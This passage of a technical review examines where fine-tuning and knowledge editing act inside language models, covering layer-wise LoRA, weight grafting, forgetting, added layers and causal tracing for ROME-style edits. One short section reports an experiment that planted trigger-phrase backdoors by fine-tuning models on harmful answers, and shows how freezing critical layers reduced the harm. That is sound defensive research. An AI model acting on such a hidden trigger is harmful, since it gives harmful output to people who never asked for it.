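In Gemma and Llama 3, copying two sets of weights from the second model into the first at the last token recovered most of the missing performance: the MLP blocks in the last quarter of the layers, and the matrices that write attention's output into the residual stream. Copying the other attention weights made little difference, as long as the model had already learned the task.

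Copying the late layers from a model that could answer correctly helped, which is important evidence that late layers don't do the same work for every fact. The weights near the output must have held information about particular actors.

It is less clear which layers enrich the name, because the test swapped the weights of every layer there. Causal tracing suggests that models enrich names in their early-to-middle layers when they recall facts from pretraining. The same layers could enrich names for new facts, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

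These results also call for caution because Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions, which is generous, and because their main data used fixed sentence templates. When they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus rewritten versions of each article, the two places together still nearly restored full performance, but each on its own had a weaker effect than with the templates.

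### Does fine-tuning move knowledge, add it or re-weight it?

There is little evidence that fine-tuning moves existing knowledge from one depth to another. Du and colleagues' maps barely changed, and Keng and Sun's two models relied on largely the same components. If a model can already retrieve a fact, adjusting how strongly later components respond may be enough to reduce the error at the output without moving the fact.

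Re-weighting therefore plausibly explains what happens when fine-tuning covers material the model learned in pretraining. It would explain why medical training added so little to Phi-3.5 and why UltraMedical began to label too many terms as jargon. But it can't fully explain how a model learns facts that were absent from pretraining. Adjusting existing knowledge couldn't supply the cast of a film that researchers have just invented, so some weights have to encode the new fact. Nief and colleagues found some of those weights in late MLP blocks.

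A typical domain dataset probably both teaches new facts and changes how the model answers. A collection of medical exam questions contains facts the model has already learned, facts that are new to it, a preferred answer format and a characteristic tone. All of these affect the weights at once, so we can't separate their effects by measuring the total change at each layer.

Weight grafting could separate the different effects of fine-tuning in a medical model. A researcher could continue pretraining on medical text that includes invented drugs, then swap the fine-tuned weights into the original model a few layers at a time. Questions about the invented drugs would show which layers had gained new facts, and questions about established drugs would show where existing knowledge had changed. Non-medical questions in the same format would show what was due to format alone.

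## Which layers should be trained to adapt a model to a domain?

Zhao and colleagues found that training only the last layers works badly, at least for mathematics. With LoRA in only the last fifth of the layers, OLMo2-1B solved 13.5% of the problems in GSM8K, compared with 19% with LoRA in every layer. In larger models, the best results came from training layers well before the output. The layers whose activations change most during fine-tuning are therefore not always the best ones to train, since ordinary fine-tuning usually changes activations most near the output. In some models this holds even when every layer's weights change by the same relative amount.

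### Training one part of the stack

Zhao and colleagues found that weight changes roughly doubled between the early and last layers of OLMo2-13B, but this result covers only the attention blocks, and they didn't divide the changes by the size of the original weights. Activations showed a similar pattern in OLMo2-32B, where the CKA similarity between the original and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94.

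The researchers next swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. When they put fine-tuned layers into the original OLMo2-13B, accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.001 for the first fifth of the layers and by 0.002 for the last fifth, and rose by 0.003 for middle layers. They suggest that new knowledge is stored mainly in the middle layers. But a gain of 0.003 is only three more correct answers per thousand questions, which is far too little to show where a model stores knowledge.

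The LoRA experiments are stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into fifths and added LoRA to some of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant. A five-digit code shows which fifths they trained, so 01000 means only one of the five. These are the best GSM8K results they report for three models:

| Model | Layers trained | Relative depth | Accuracy | LoRA in all layers |
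|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 01000 | 20–40% | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2-13B | 01110 | 20–80% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo2-32B | 01100 | 20–60% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The best-performing segment in OLMo2-7B, 01000, must be the second fifth of the layers from the input, or roughly layers 7–12 of 32, because Zhao and colleagues call 10000 the bottom segment and describe 00001 as adapting only the output mapping. They call 01000 the "upper-middle" segment, which could lead readers to train the wrong layers, nearer the output.

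All three winning settings include the second fifth of the layers and leave out the first and last. The gain in OLMo2-7B is large, but the other two gains are only three points each. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Comparing the best of several settings with a single baseline also tends to overstate the gain. Oddly, the two larger models did worse than OLMo2-7B, which suggests that the training method held them back.

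Zhao and colleagues ran a finer test on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, by training one tenth of OLMo2-13B's layers at a time. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first tenth to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. They conclude that 20–80% of depth is a broad, stable region for training. The region seems narrower from their results, because the tenth at 60–70% did no better than the first, and the tenth at 70–80% scored almost three points lower than the first. ToxiGen is usually a yes-or-no judgement, and if that was true here, all of these scores are worse than random guessing.

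### Why a late change may come too late

Looped models may explain the advantage of earlier layers. These models pass the text through the same stack of layers several times, so a change near the end of one loop can still affect the middle layers of the next. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested LoRA at single layers of Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, and measured how many lines of a multi-step problem the model could work through.

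When LoRA was active only in the last of four loops, applying it at layer 6 extended the model's reach from 2.5 lines to 21.6. Applying it at layer 20 extended the reach only to 2.6 lines, although the model learned the answer format. When LoRA was active in every loop, applying it at layer 20 also extended the reach to at least 24 lines, because the middle layers of the next loop could use the change.

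The change apparently has to come before the particular layers that do multi-step work finish, and the number of remaining layers doesn't explain the results on its own. In Ouro-2.6B, LoRA at layer 24 in the last loop still had 24 layers after it but reached only 4.7 lines, compared with 9.6 at layer 12.

Most models run through their layers only once, so earlier layers can't process a change made in a later one. If the same thing happens in OLMo2, training the second fifth of its layers would help with mathematics because most of the layers that do the calculation come later. There is no reason to expect the same advantage for changes that affect only how the answer looks.

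### Can activations show which layers to train?

Testing every part of a model is expensive, so some researchers try to choose layers before training starts. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared each layer's activations with those of the $k$ layers on either side:

$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j\neq 0}}^{k}\mathrm{CKA}(X_\ell, X_{\ell+j})$$

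Here $X_\ell$ contains the last-token activations at layer $\ell$ for a set of texts. A low $\delta_\ell$ means that the model sharply rearranges these activations around that layer. In the 32-layer LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this happened between layers 8 and 14 (25–44% of depth) on all five datasets tested.

To test whether fine-tuning depends on these layers, Liu and colleagues put the original weights back into fine-tuned models, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the error rose. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the error was between −0.84 and −0.88, so training mattered most in the layers with the sharpest shifts. They describe these as the layers that fine-tuning modifies most, but their test measures how much the result depends on each layer's changes, which is more useful to know than how large the changes are.

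This way of choosing layers might not work for base models, which have had no chat training and are often the starting point for continued pretraining. For the base version of LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.15.

Liu and colleagues then trained only the five layers with the lowest $\delta_\ell$ in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. On Dolly (general instructions) and OpenBookQA (science questions), test error fell faster than when they trained the five layers with the highest $\delta_\ell$, and came close to that of training the whole model. They call this domain adaptation, but neither dataset covers a specialist field, and they report test error over at most 50 training steps, not final accuracy. The activations also changed little after layer 15, so the highest-$\delta_\ell$ layers were probably in the second half of the model. Training the layers at 25–45% of depth without measuring $\delta_\ell$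 might have worked equally well.

The same layers are also an entry point for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular phrase sets off. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful requests, half of which contained a trigger phrase and came with a harmful answer. They then measured how often GPT-4 gave the model's responses the highest harmfulness rating:

| Model | No layers frozen | Five non-critical layers frozen | Five critical layers frozen |
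|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the non-critical layers prevented much of the harm, so part of the benefit comes from training fewer layers. Freezing the critical layers prevented more of it in every model. But a hospital that froze the critical layers would probably also slow down the learning it wanted, since those layers adapted fastest to harmless data.

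Probes are another way to choose layers. In *LAET*, Ahad, Kabir and colleagues (2025) adapted three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to finance. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on each layer's activations and fine-tuned only the layers whose probes did best. They then combined those layers' predictions by vote. With Phi-3.5-mini, this method scored two to four points higher on text classification than DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

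The voting could explain the whole improvement, because combining several predictions often helps regardless of which layers produce them. Ahad and colleagues didn't train the layers with poor probe scores for comparison, so the result can't show that the layers with good scores are the best ones to train. Some of the scores for predicting financial risk are also misleading. On six of nine such datasets, the adapted Gemma-2-2B had an accuracy of 74–100% but a Matthews correlation, which measures how well predictions track the right answers, of 0.00, the same as a model that always answered "no fraud".

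### Forgetting at different depths

A model that learns medicine may get worse at everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhao and colleagues argue that training the middle layers reduces it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two sets of instruction prompts:

| Layers of OLMo2-13B trained | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
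| 00110 | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| 10000 | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| 00001 | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |

The order fits the paper's argument, but the largest gap is only 1.3%. Perplexity on instruction prompts is also an indirect measure of whether a model has retained its knowledge of history or law. The middle setting, 00110, isn't the one that performed best on mathematics in this model, so the table doesn't show that a single choice of layers gives both benefits.

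Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, recommend protecting the lower layers and letting the higher ones change. They based this on a version of causal tracing that works for long answers because it adds noise to random tokens and sums the indirect effect over every token of the correct answer. They then averaged the results over many examples and expressed each layer's effect as a share of the total.

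In Llama2-7B, the lower layers had the largest effects. In versions fine-tuned for mathematics and code, the effects moved towards higher layers. The paper concludes that general world knowledge is in the lower layers and task knowledge is in the higher ones.

The tracing doesn't quite support that distinction. The lower layers also had the largest effects for mathematics and code in the original model, so the contrast is between the model before and after training, rather than between two kinds of knowledge. The change after training also differs from what Du and colleagues found for simple facts, where the maps were nearly unchanged. Possible reasons are that long mathematical solutions may behave differently from statements about cities, and that Llama2-7B may have had more to learn.

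L2-LoRA adds a penalty to the training error, so that changes to some layers cost more than others:

$$\text{total error} = \text{task error} + \eta\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert^2$$

The weight $s_\ell$ can come from causal tracing, but Zhang and colleagues also propose a simple schedule that avoids the cost of tracing. It is 1 in the first third of the layers, falls through the middle third and stays at a minimum $\tau$ in the last third. In the middle third, it follows

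$$s_\ell = \tau + (1-\tau)\left(1-\frac{\ell-\ell_i}{\ell_f-\ell_i}\right)^3$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_f$ are the layers at which the fall begins and ends. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a layer halfway through the model would have a weight of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.21$. The penalty therefore drops quickly once it starts to fall.

After training on mathematics, Llama2-7B scored 65.3% on GSM8K with L2-LoRA, 60.6% with ordinary LoRA and 66.5% with full fine-tuning. The evidence on forgetting is weaker. Training the older Llama-7B on common-sense questions lowered its MMLU score from 29.8% to 23.1% with LoRA, but only to 28.3% with L2-LoRA. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose. After training on two more tasks, its score was about 23% with either method.

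Zhang and colleagues did not compare their schedule with an equal penalty on every layer. The benefit could come from limiting the size of the changes in general rather than from protecting the lower layers. A separate experiment on Llama2-7B does show an effect of depth, using MMLU and AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems:

| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 3.29% |
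| First two | 40.37% | 3.29% |
| First six | 41.71% | 11.14% |
| Last two | 43.85% | 13.42% |
| Last six | 43.88% | 17.22% |

Training the first two layers damaged general knowledge and taught the model nothing useful, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' poor results for the first fifth of the layers. Training the last two helped without much forgetting. But the untrained model scored 3.29% on simple sums, which suggests that it was failing to present its answers properly, and training the late layers may be enough to fix that. The table also has no row for training six middle layers.

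Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, provide clearer evidence on forgetting in continued pretraining, although they studied languages rather than domains. They trained Gemma-3-4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. Its average score on a reading-comprehension test fell from about 70% to 60%. They then restored the original weights in six layers at a time, leaving the other 28 as they were after training:

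| Layers restored | Relative depth | Change in comprehension, points | Change in translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0–18% | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | 15–32% | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | 29–47% | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27–32 | 79–97% | +0.4 | −18.5 |

Restoring layers 10–15 recovered more than half of the lost comprehension. Restoring late layers destroyed much of the new translation ability but barely affected comprehension.

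Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model for each of five language families. Freezing layers 10–15 throughout training gave an average comprehension score of about 71%, compared with 70% without freezing. Restoring the layers after training worked equally well. Models with frozen layers learned the languages slightly less well, with a perplexity on new text of 7.56 compared with 7.30 without freezing, but this was still well below the original model's 10.19. For translation, freezing the layers that had looked best in the restoration test did not help in three of the five families.

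Zhao and colleagues favor training the middle layers to improve mathematical reasoning, whereas Ahuja and Blevins favor protecting them to keep comprehension intact while the model learns new languages. Earlier work that they describe combined both ideas by joining the outer layers of a model adapted to a language with the middle layers of one adapted to mathematics. Medical text in English requires little new grammar, so a medical model might gain less from adapting the outer and middle layers separately.

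### Adding new layers

Another way to limit forgetting is to leave the original layers alone and add new ones. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine and mathematics. They bypassed each layer in turn and measured how much the model's error on general text rose. In the Qwen3 models, the early layers mattered most and the later ones progressively less. They then copied the layers that mattered least and set the copies' output matrices to zero so that the expanded model initially behaved exactly like the original.

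During continued pretraining, each part of a new layer had its own learning rate:

$$\text{rate} = 2\,(1 - I)\times\text{base rate}$$

Here $I$ is the part's importance for general text. A part with $I = 0.2$ is trained at 1.6 times the base learning rate, and a part with $I = 0.9$ at 0.2 times.

These results are for Llama3-8B after training on medical text. MedQA is a medical exam in English, and CMB is one in Chinese. LLaMA-Pro, an earlier method, adds new layers at regular intervals.

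| Method | MMLU | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3% | 58.9% | 35.6% |
| All weights trained | 59.2% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| LoRA | 64.3% | 58.8% | 48.2% |
| LLaMA-Pro | 64.2% | 59.9% | 47.1% |
| ADEPT | 65.2% | 61.2% | 61.8% |

On CMB, ADEPT learned as much as full training and avoided almost all of the forgetting. Most of the medical improvement was on the Chinese exam. The model's score on a general test in Chinese hardly changed under full training, so better Chinese alone doesn't explain the gain. The model may have learned medical facts, or become familiar with the style of Chinese medical exams.

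ADEPT differs from LLaMA-Pro in both the position of the new layers and their learning rates, so only a version with ordinary learning rates can isolate the effect of position. In Qwen3-1.7B, that version performed about as well as regular spacing, doing better on two of five tests and worse on three. In Llama3-8B, it did about 3.5 points better on the two Chinese medical exams. So there is some evidence that position matters, but the effect depends on the model.

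The test without added layers is less reliable because all five of its scores for Qwen3-1.7B are identical to those for ordinary LoRA in the main results, which looks like a copying error.

*SIA* (2026) describes a similar approach for a shopping search system. Its developers inserted new layers between the existing layers with the most similar weights, then trained the new layers at a higher learning rate. ADEPT uses a different rule to choose where new layers go, and a direct comparison of the two rules would be useful.

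### New words, facts, reasoning and answer formats

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, studied several kinds of learning that a medical dataset combines. They invented words, facts, rules for when to act, causal relationships and procedures, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each kind separately. They added LoRA either to all 32 layers or to eight early, eight middle or eight late layers.

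A model might learn, for example, that "daxel" means "bird". Acquisition is its accuracy when asked directly what a daxel is, including in different words. Transfer is its accuracy in new uses, such as working out what built a nest from "the daxel built a nest". The table gives acquisition first and transfer second, in per cent:

| What the model learned | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
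| New words | 97 / 41 | 86 / 51 | 76 / 55 | 100 / 85 |
| New facts | 32 / 20 | 38 / 35 | 52 / 63 | 90 / 82 |
| When to take an action | 84 / 88 | 88 / 90 | 93 / 88 | 94 / 94 |
| Cause and effect | 94 / 55 | 99 / 68 | 96 / 59 | 100 / 80 |
| Procedures | 75 / 34 | 76 / 62 | 60 / 59 | 83 / 69 |

**New vocabulary.** Training only the early layers taught the model the meanings of invented words almost perfectly, which fits the evidence that models join word fragments there. But the model often failed to use the words in new ways unless every layer was trained. Each invented word also stood for something the model already knew. A new drug has unfamiliar properties as well as an unfamiliar name, so training only the early layers would probably not be enough.

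For learning new facts, training only the late layers worked best of the three restricted options, but training all layers worked much better. This fits well with the film experiments by Nief and colleagues, which found two routes, one at the name and one just before the answer. Training only the late layers would leave out most of the enrichment at the name.

For reasoning, middle layers gave the best transfer among the restricted options, for both causes and procedures. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues' results and the Ouro experiments also favour layers before the last part of the stack. The best position varies by model, as the critical layers Nepal and colleagues found ranged from 47% to 82% of depth.

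Late layers can often learn an answer format by themselves. LoRA at layer 20 of Ouro-1.4B taught the model the format without improving its reasoning, and late layers learned Ramnauth and Scassellati's action labels almost as well as the full stack. Learning when not to use a label was harder, and models with trained middle layers correctly withheld the action 86% of the time, compared with 64% for models with trained late layers.

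Models trained on new facts also often accepted false versions of them. After learning that Lumo is the capital of the invented country Norvessa, a model should answer "no" when asked whether the capital is Merin. Models answered such questions correctly only 33% of the time when all layers were trained, and 57% of the time when only late layers were trained. A medical model could likewise learn that a new drug treats one condition and then wrongly agree that it treats several others.

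All-layer LoRA had four times as many trainable parameters as the restricted versions, so Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the tests with roughly equal numbers. For facts, training all layers still gave clearly better transfer than training late layers, at 86% against 65%. For words, the result reversed when they shrank the all-layer version, and training early layers gave better transfer, at 64% against 53%, although the scores varied widely across the three training runs.

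They also tested four other models. In all five, late layers transferred facts better than early ones, and middle layers transferred procedures better than early ones. But which model was used explained 34% of the variation in their results, while the kind of learning explained 25%. A rule based only on the kind of material would therefore miss much of what determines the best layers.

### When to test several depths

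LoRA in all layers is a sensible choice for a first attempt. It gave the best transfer for every kind of learning in Ramnauth and Scassellati's main experiment, and a typical medical dataset mixes several kinds. The main evidence against it comes from mathematics, where the gain was large in only one model. Training just the last layers is reasonable if the hospital only wants a different answer format. There is little reason to train just the first few.

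Testing several depths makes sense when the first attempt has a specific fault, such as lost general ability, answers that are right only for the wording used in training, or facts applied where they don't belong. It also makes sense if a developer will adapt the same model many times, because the effort of the search is then spread over many projects.

As a first test, a developer can switch LoRA off in one block of layers at a time and measure medical and general accuracy again. This needs no further training because LoRA adds $BA$ to the original weights. Ahuja and Blevins used the same idea when they restored layers in Gemma. If switching LoRA off in one block restores general ability without much loss in medicine, the developer could leave it off there permanently or freeze that block in the next training run. Ahuja and Blevins's translation results show why the new run needs its own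 test.

A full search would train a separate model for each position, with the same number of trainable parameters and several random starting points. It should also use one set of questions to choose the layers and another to measure the result. Suppose five settings would all answer 30% of questions correctly in the long run, and the developer tests each on 200 questions. The standard error is

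$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}} \approx 3.2\%$$

If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 34%, even though none of the five is really better than the others. Many of the gains in these studies are no larger than this chance increase.

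## Does finding where knowledge is used show where to edit it?

Suppose a new guideline replaced ethosuximide with Calmivane, the invented drug, as the first choice for absence seizures. A hospital would want its model to give the new answer however a doctor phrased the question, without changing its answers about other kinds of epilepsy. Model editing is meant to do this by changing a small part of the weights.

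Many editing methods begin by looking for the place where the model recalls the old fact. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. A component is causally involved in recalling a fact.
2. The component therefore stores the fact.
3. Changing the component is therefore the best way to change the fact.

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) explains that they use a large tracing effect either to identify the layer or to justify a fixed choice. *Moir* (2026) traced six models and picked the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect peaked at layer 4 of 32, so tracing doesn't always point to the middle layers. In Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, whereas Du and colleagues' maps for Llama hardly changed.

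### Where the argument can fail

Even finding where knowledge is used is uncertain, because causal tracing usually restores several layers at once, and Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have a backup route.

A component can also help produce an answer without storing any of the fact. An attention head that copies information from "seizures" to the end of the prompt helps produce "ethosuximide", but it may do the same for any drug. Disabling it could stop the model from answering correctly, even though the link between the condition and the drug is stored in other weights.

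Even if a layer stores the fact, another layer may be a better place to change it. Suppose the MLP block at layer 10 raises the score of "ethosuximide" by 4, and an edit at layer 20 raises the score of "Calmivane" by 6. The model now gives the new answer, although layer 10 still stores the old one. An edit at layer 10 could fail if another part of the model also raised the score of "ethosuximide".

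### How an edit can ignore the old fact

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, changes one matrix in one MLP block: the matrix $W$ that projects the block's expanded vector back into the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $v$. The key is the expanded vector at the last token of the subject, which is "seizures" in this example.

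ROME first searches for a value $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Calmivane". It then changes the matrix so that the key produces this value:

$$(W + \Delta)k = v^*$$

The simplest solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

This doesn't change the output for any key orthogonal to $k$. ROME's own formula also uses statistics about typical keys so that the edit disturbs other facts less.

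These equations have a solution at every layer, whether or not that layer stored "ethosuximide". The edit works as long as the later layers can turn $v^*$ into the right word.

### The 2023 turning point

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether facts are easiest to change where causal tracing finds them. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, could already complete, and applied ROME at nine different layers. The main measure of success was how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

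$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.90.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, tended to be slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13. If the usual argument were right, they would have been easier to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

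The study then used regression to compare two predictors of success, the choice of layer and the tracing effect. These are the shares of variation ($R^2$) that they explained for ROME:

| Predictor | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0.947 | 0.279 | 0.011 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.303 | 0.015 |

For the original wording, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1%. Most of that variation probably comes from the last layer doing badly, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. A developer could therefore have chosen almost any of the others. Paraphrase scores are a fairer test of the tracing effect because the layer explains much less of their variation, but the tracing effect still added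 only 2.4 percentage points.

Tracing was almost useless for predicting editing success even for the 74 facts in the study whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This suggests that the problem isn't just that facts are spread so widely that every layer holds part of them. Tracing by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them gave the same result.

Causal tracing was also little help in predicting how well other kinds of edit would work. The researchers tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model produce the right answer from the noisy input that causal tracing uses. The last of these was the closest match to the tracing experiment, but even there the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in edit success. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. Causal tracing may therefore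 correctly show where a model carries information about a fact without showing where to edit it.

### Random locations can work as well

Before 2023, researchers often treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right component. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this assumption on truthfulness rather than a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

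Following earlier work, they used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit to 16 random heads worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This difference looks like good evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness.

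The fixed vector was far from the best possible edit, however. Wang and Veitch replaced it with one trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. For a set $S$ of heads in one layer, the residual stream becomes

$$h' = h + (a \cdot o)\sum_{j\in S} W_j b_j$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, $W_j$ is the matrix through which head $j$ writes to the residual stream, and $a$ and $b_j$ are learned during training.

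With these optimal edits, the 16 heads chosen by probing did about as well as full alignment, in which Wang and Veitch trained the attention output matrices of every layer. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. When 24 randomly chosen heads were each edited on their own, five matched full alignment, and none of the five had scored highly in the probing test.

A successful edit is weak evidence of localization if edits elsewhere would also succeed. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

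$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{right head})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{other head})}$$

Editing worked on about 21% of randomly chosen single heads, so a successful edit can raise the odds that a head controls truthfulness by a factor of at most $1/0.21 \approx 4.8$. If one head among 1,024 controlled truthfulness, a successful edit would raise the chance of having found it from about 0.1% to 0.5%. The evidence is even weaker for sets of 16 heads, because random sets often work too.

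The edits were only partly local, because they wrote only to the chosen heads but $a$ could draw on every head in the layer. Truthfulness may also be easier to change from many places in the model than a drug recommendation is. Editing the probed heads gave slightly higher multiple-choice scores, so those heads may have a special role that the main test missed.

### What 160 locations show about depth

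*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of sensitivity to location when editing individual facts rather than a broad behaviour such as truthfulness. Earlier studies that used fine-tuning for edits trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. The paper first corrected this by going through the whole set of facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training, which raised one method's success in LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%.

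Yang and colleagues then compared 160 locations in that model by separately training five parts of each of its 32 layers: the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP block, the matrix that expands the MLP's input, and the matrix that projects the result back. Every run used the same 1,000 facts.

| Test | Best layers | Best parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | Nearly all | Projecting matrix was the most stable |
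| Gives it for paraphrases | Early, around 3–8, with a smaller peak around 20–25 | Whole layer or whole MLP block |
| Keeps other abilities | Later, with another peak in early layers | Either MLP matrix alone |

The general pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Editing nearly any location can teach the model a fact, but the layers that best help it use the fact in new wordings differ from those that best protect its other abilities. Yang and colleagues prioritized other abilities and chose layer 22 for LLaMA-3-8B and layer 23 for Mistral-7B, which are later layers but only 70–75% of the way through the models. For Qwen2.5-7B they chose layer 6, 25% of the way through, so the preference for later layers isn't universal.

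Ramnauth and Scassellati found that late layers are better for learning new facts, which seems to conflict with the advantage of early layers for paraphrases. But in their experiments, early layers failed to learn many of the facts at all, and the facts were about invented subjects, so the model had no existing knowledge to modify.

Yang and colleagues argue that more varied training examples can overcome poor results on paraphrases. On one dataset, adding five versions of each question with random text in front raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 11.8% to 44.9%. But the test questions also had irrelevant text in front, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model would do better on reworded questions.

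A smaller experiment tested 930 medical edits at the locations already chosen. About 98% succeeded in all three models, and LLaMA-3-8B's general ability fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.9%. The experiment didn't include paraphrased questions, so it doesn't show whether a doctor who worded a question differently would get the new answer. It also didn't compare edits at different depths.

### Two diffusion models, two answers

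Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the link between localization and editing depends on how a model generates text. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo studied LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch as a masked diffusion model, and Dream, which began as the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B.

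They edited four adjacent layers at a time, using an adapted version of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. They then compared editing success with the causal tracing effect for the same layers, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the layers in the same order:

| Model | Tracing and editing success | Tracing and setting MLP outputs to zero |
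|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Dream | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The localization methods agree with each other in both models, so unreliable tracing is unlikely to explain Dream's low correlation. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits worked well across a much broader range of layers. When many layers work about equally well, their ranking means little, so a low correlation doesn't imply that tracing identified bad layers to edit.

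LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If both tracing effects and editing success decline with depth, any other measure that declines with depth would correlate with success too. The correlation is also consistent with the GPT-J result, because Park and Jo compared averages across layers, while the GPT-J correlation of −0.13 was across individual facts at one layer. Tracing could identify a good layer on average without showing which facts are easiest to edit there.

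In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the mismatch was between tokens rather than layers. Tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject's name, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last token.

A good location doesn't guarantee a good edit. In LLaDA, the success rate fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers, which would be a problem for many drug names. The original method prepared the edit only for a completely blank answer. When Park and Jo also prepared it for partly completed answers, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers.

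### What localization may still be good for

The best defence of localization is that a model can give the new answer even if the edit hasn't properly replaced the old fact. In the Calmivane example, the edit at layer 20 overrides the old answer for one kind of prompt but leaves the original link in place. The model might still use that link to answer a multiple-choice question.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found evidence for this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wanted the models to associate certain athletes with the wrong sport. They looked for the MLP blocks that add an athlete's sport to the representation of the name, instead of using causal tracing. To find these "fact lookup" layers, they checked where a probe's accuracy in predicting the sport rose quickly.

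Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits to components chosen by other methods, with an advantage of more than 40% in how often the models chose the new sport. They were also harder to undo with further training. Editing components chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, and probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly in early layers afterwards. Guo and colleagues suggest that causal tracing favours components that extract and format a fact rather than those that look it up.

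The advantage depended on the edit. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most ways of choosing which components to edit worked about equally well. On a broader set of facts, editing the lookup layers again worked better for paraphrases and multiple-choice questions, and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, also found that a careful choice of layer can matter more for paraphrases than for the original wording. They scored each layer by how closely the weight changes that would make the old answer more likely align with those that would favour the new one:

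$$s_\ell = \sum_i g_\ell(\text{old}_i)\cdot g_\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$, and the sum is over the facts to edit. They compared the highest-scoring layer with the average of three random ones:

| Model | Original wording, random | Original wording, chosen | Paraphrases, random | Paraphrases, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
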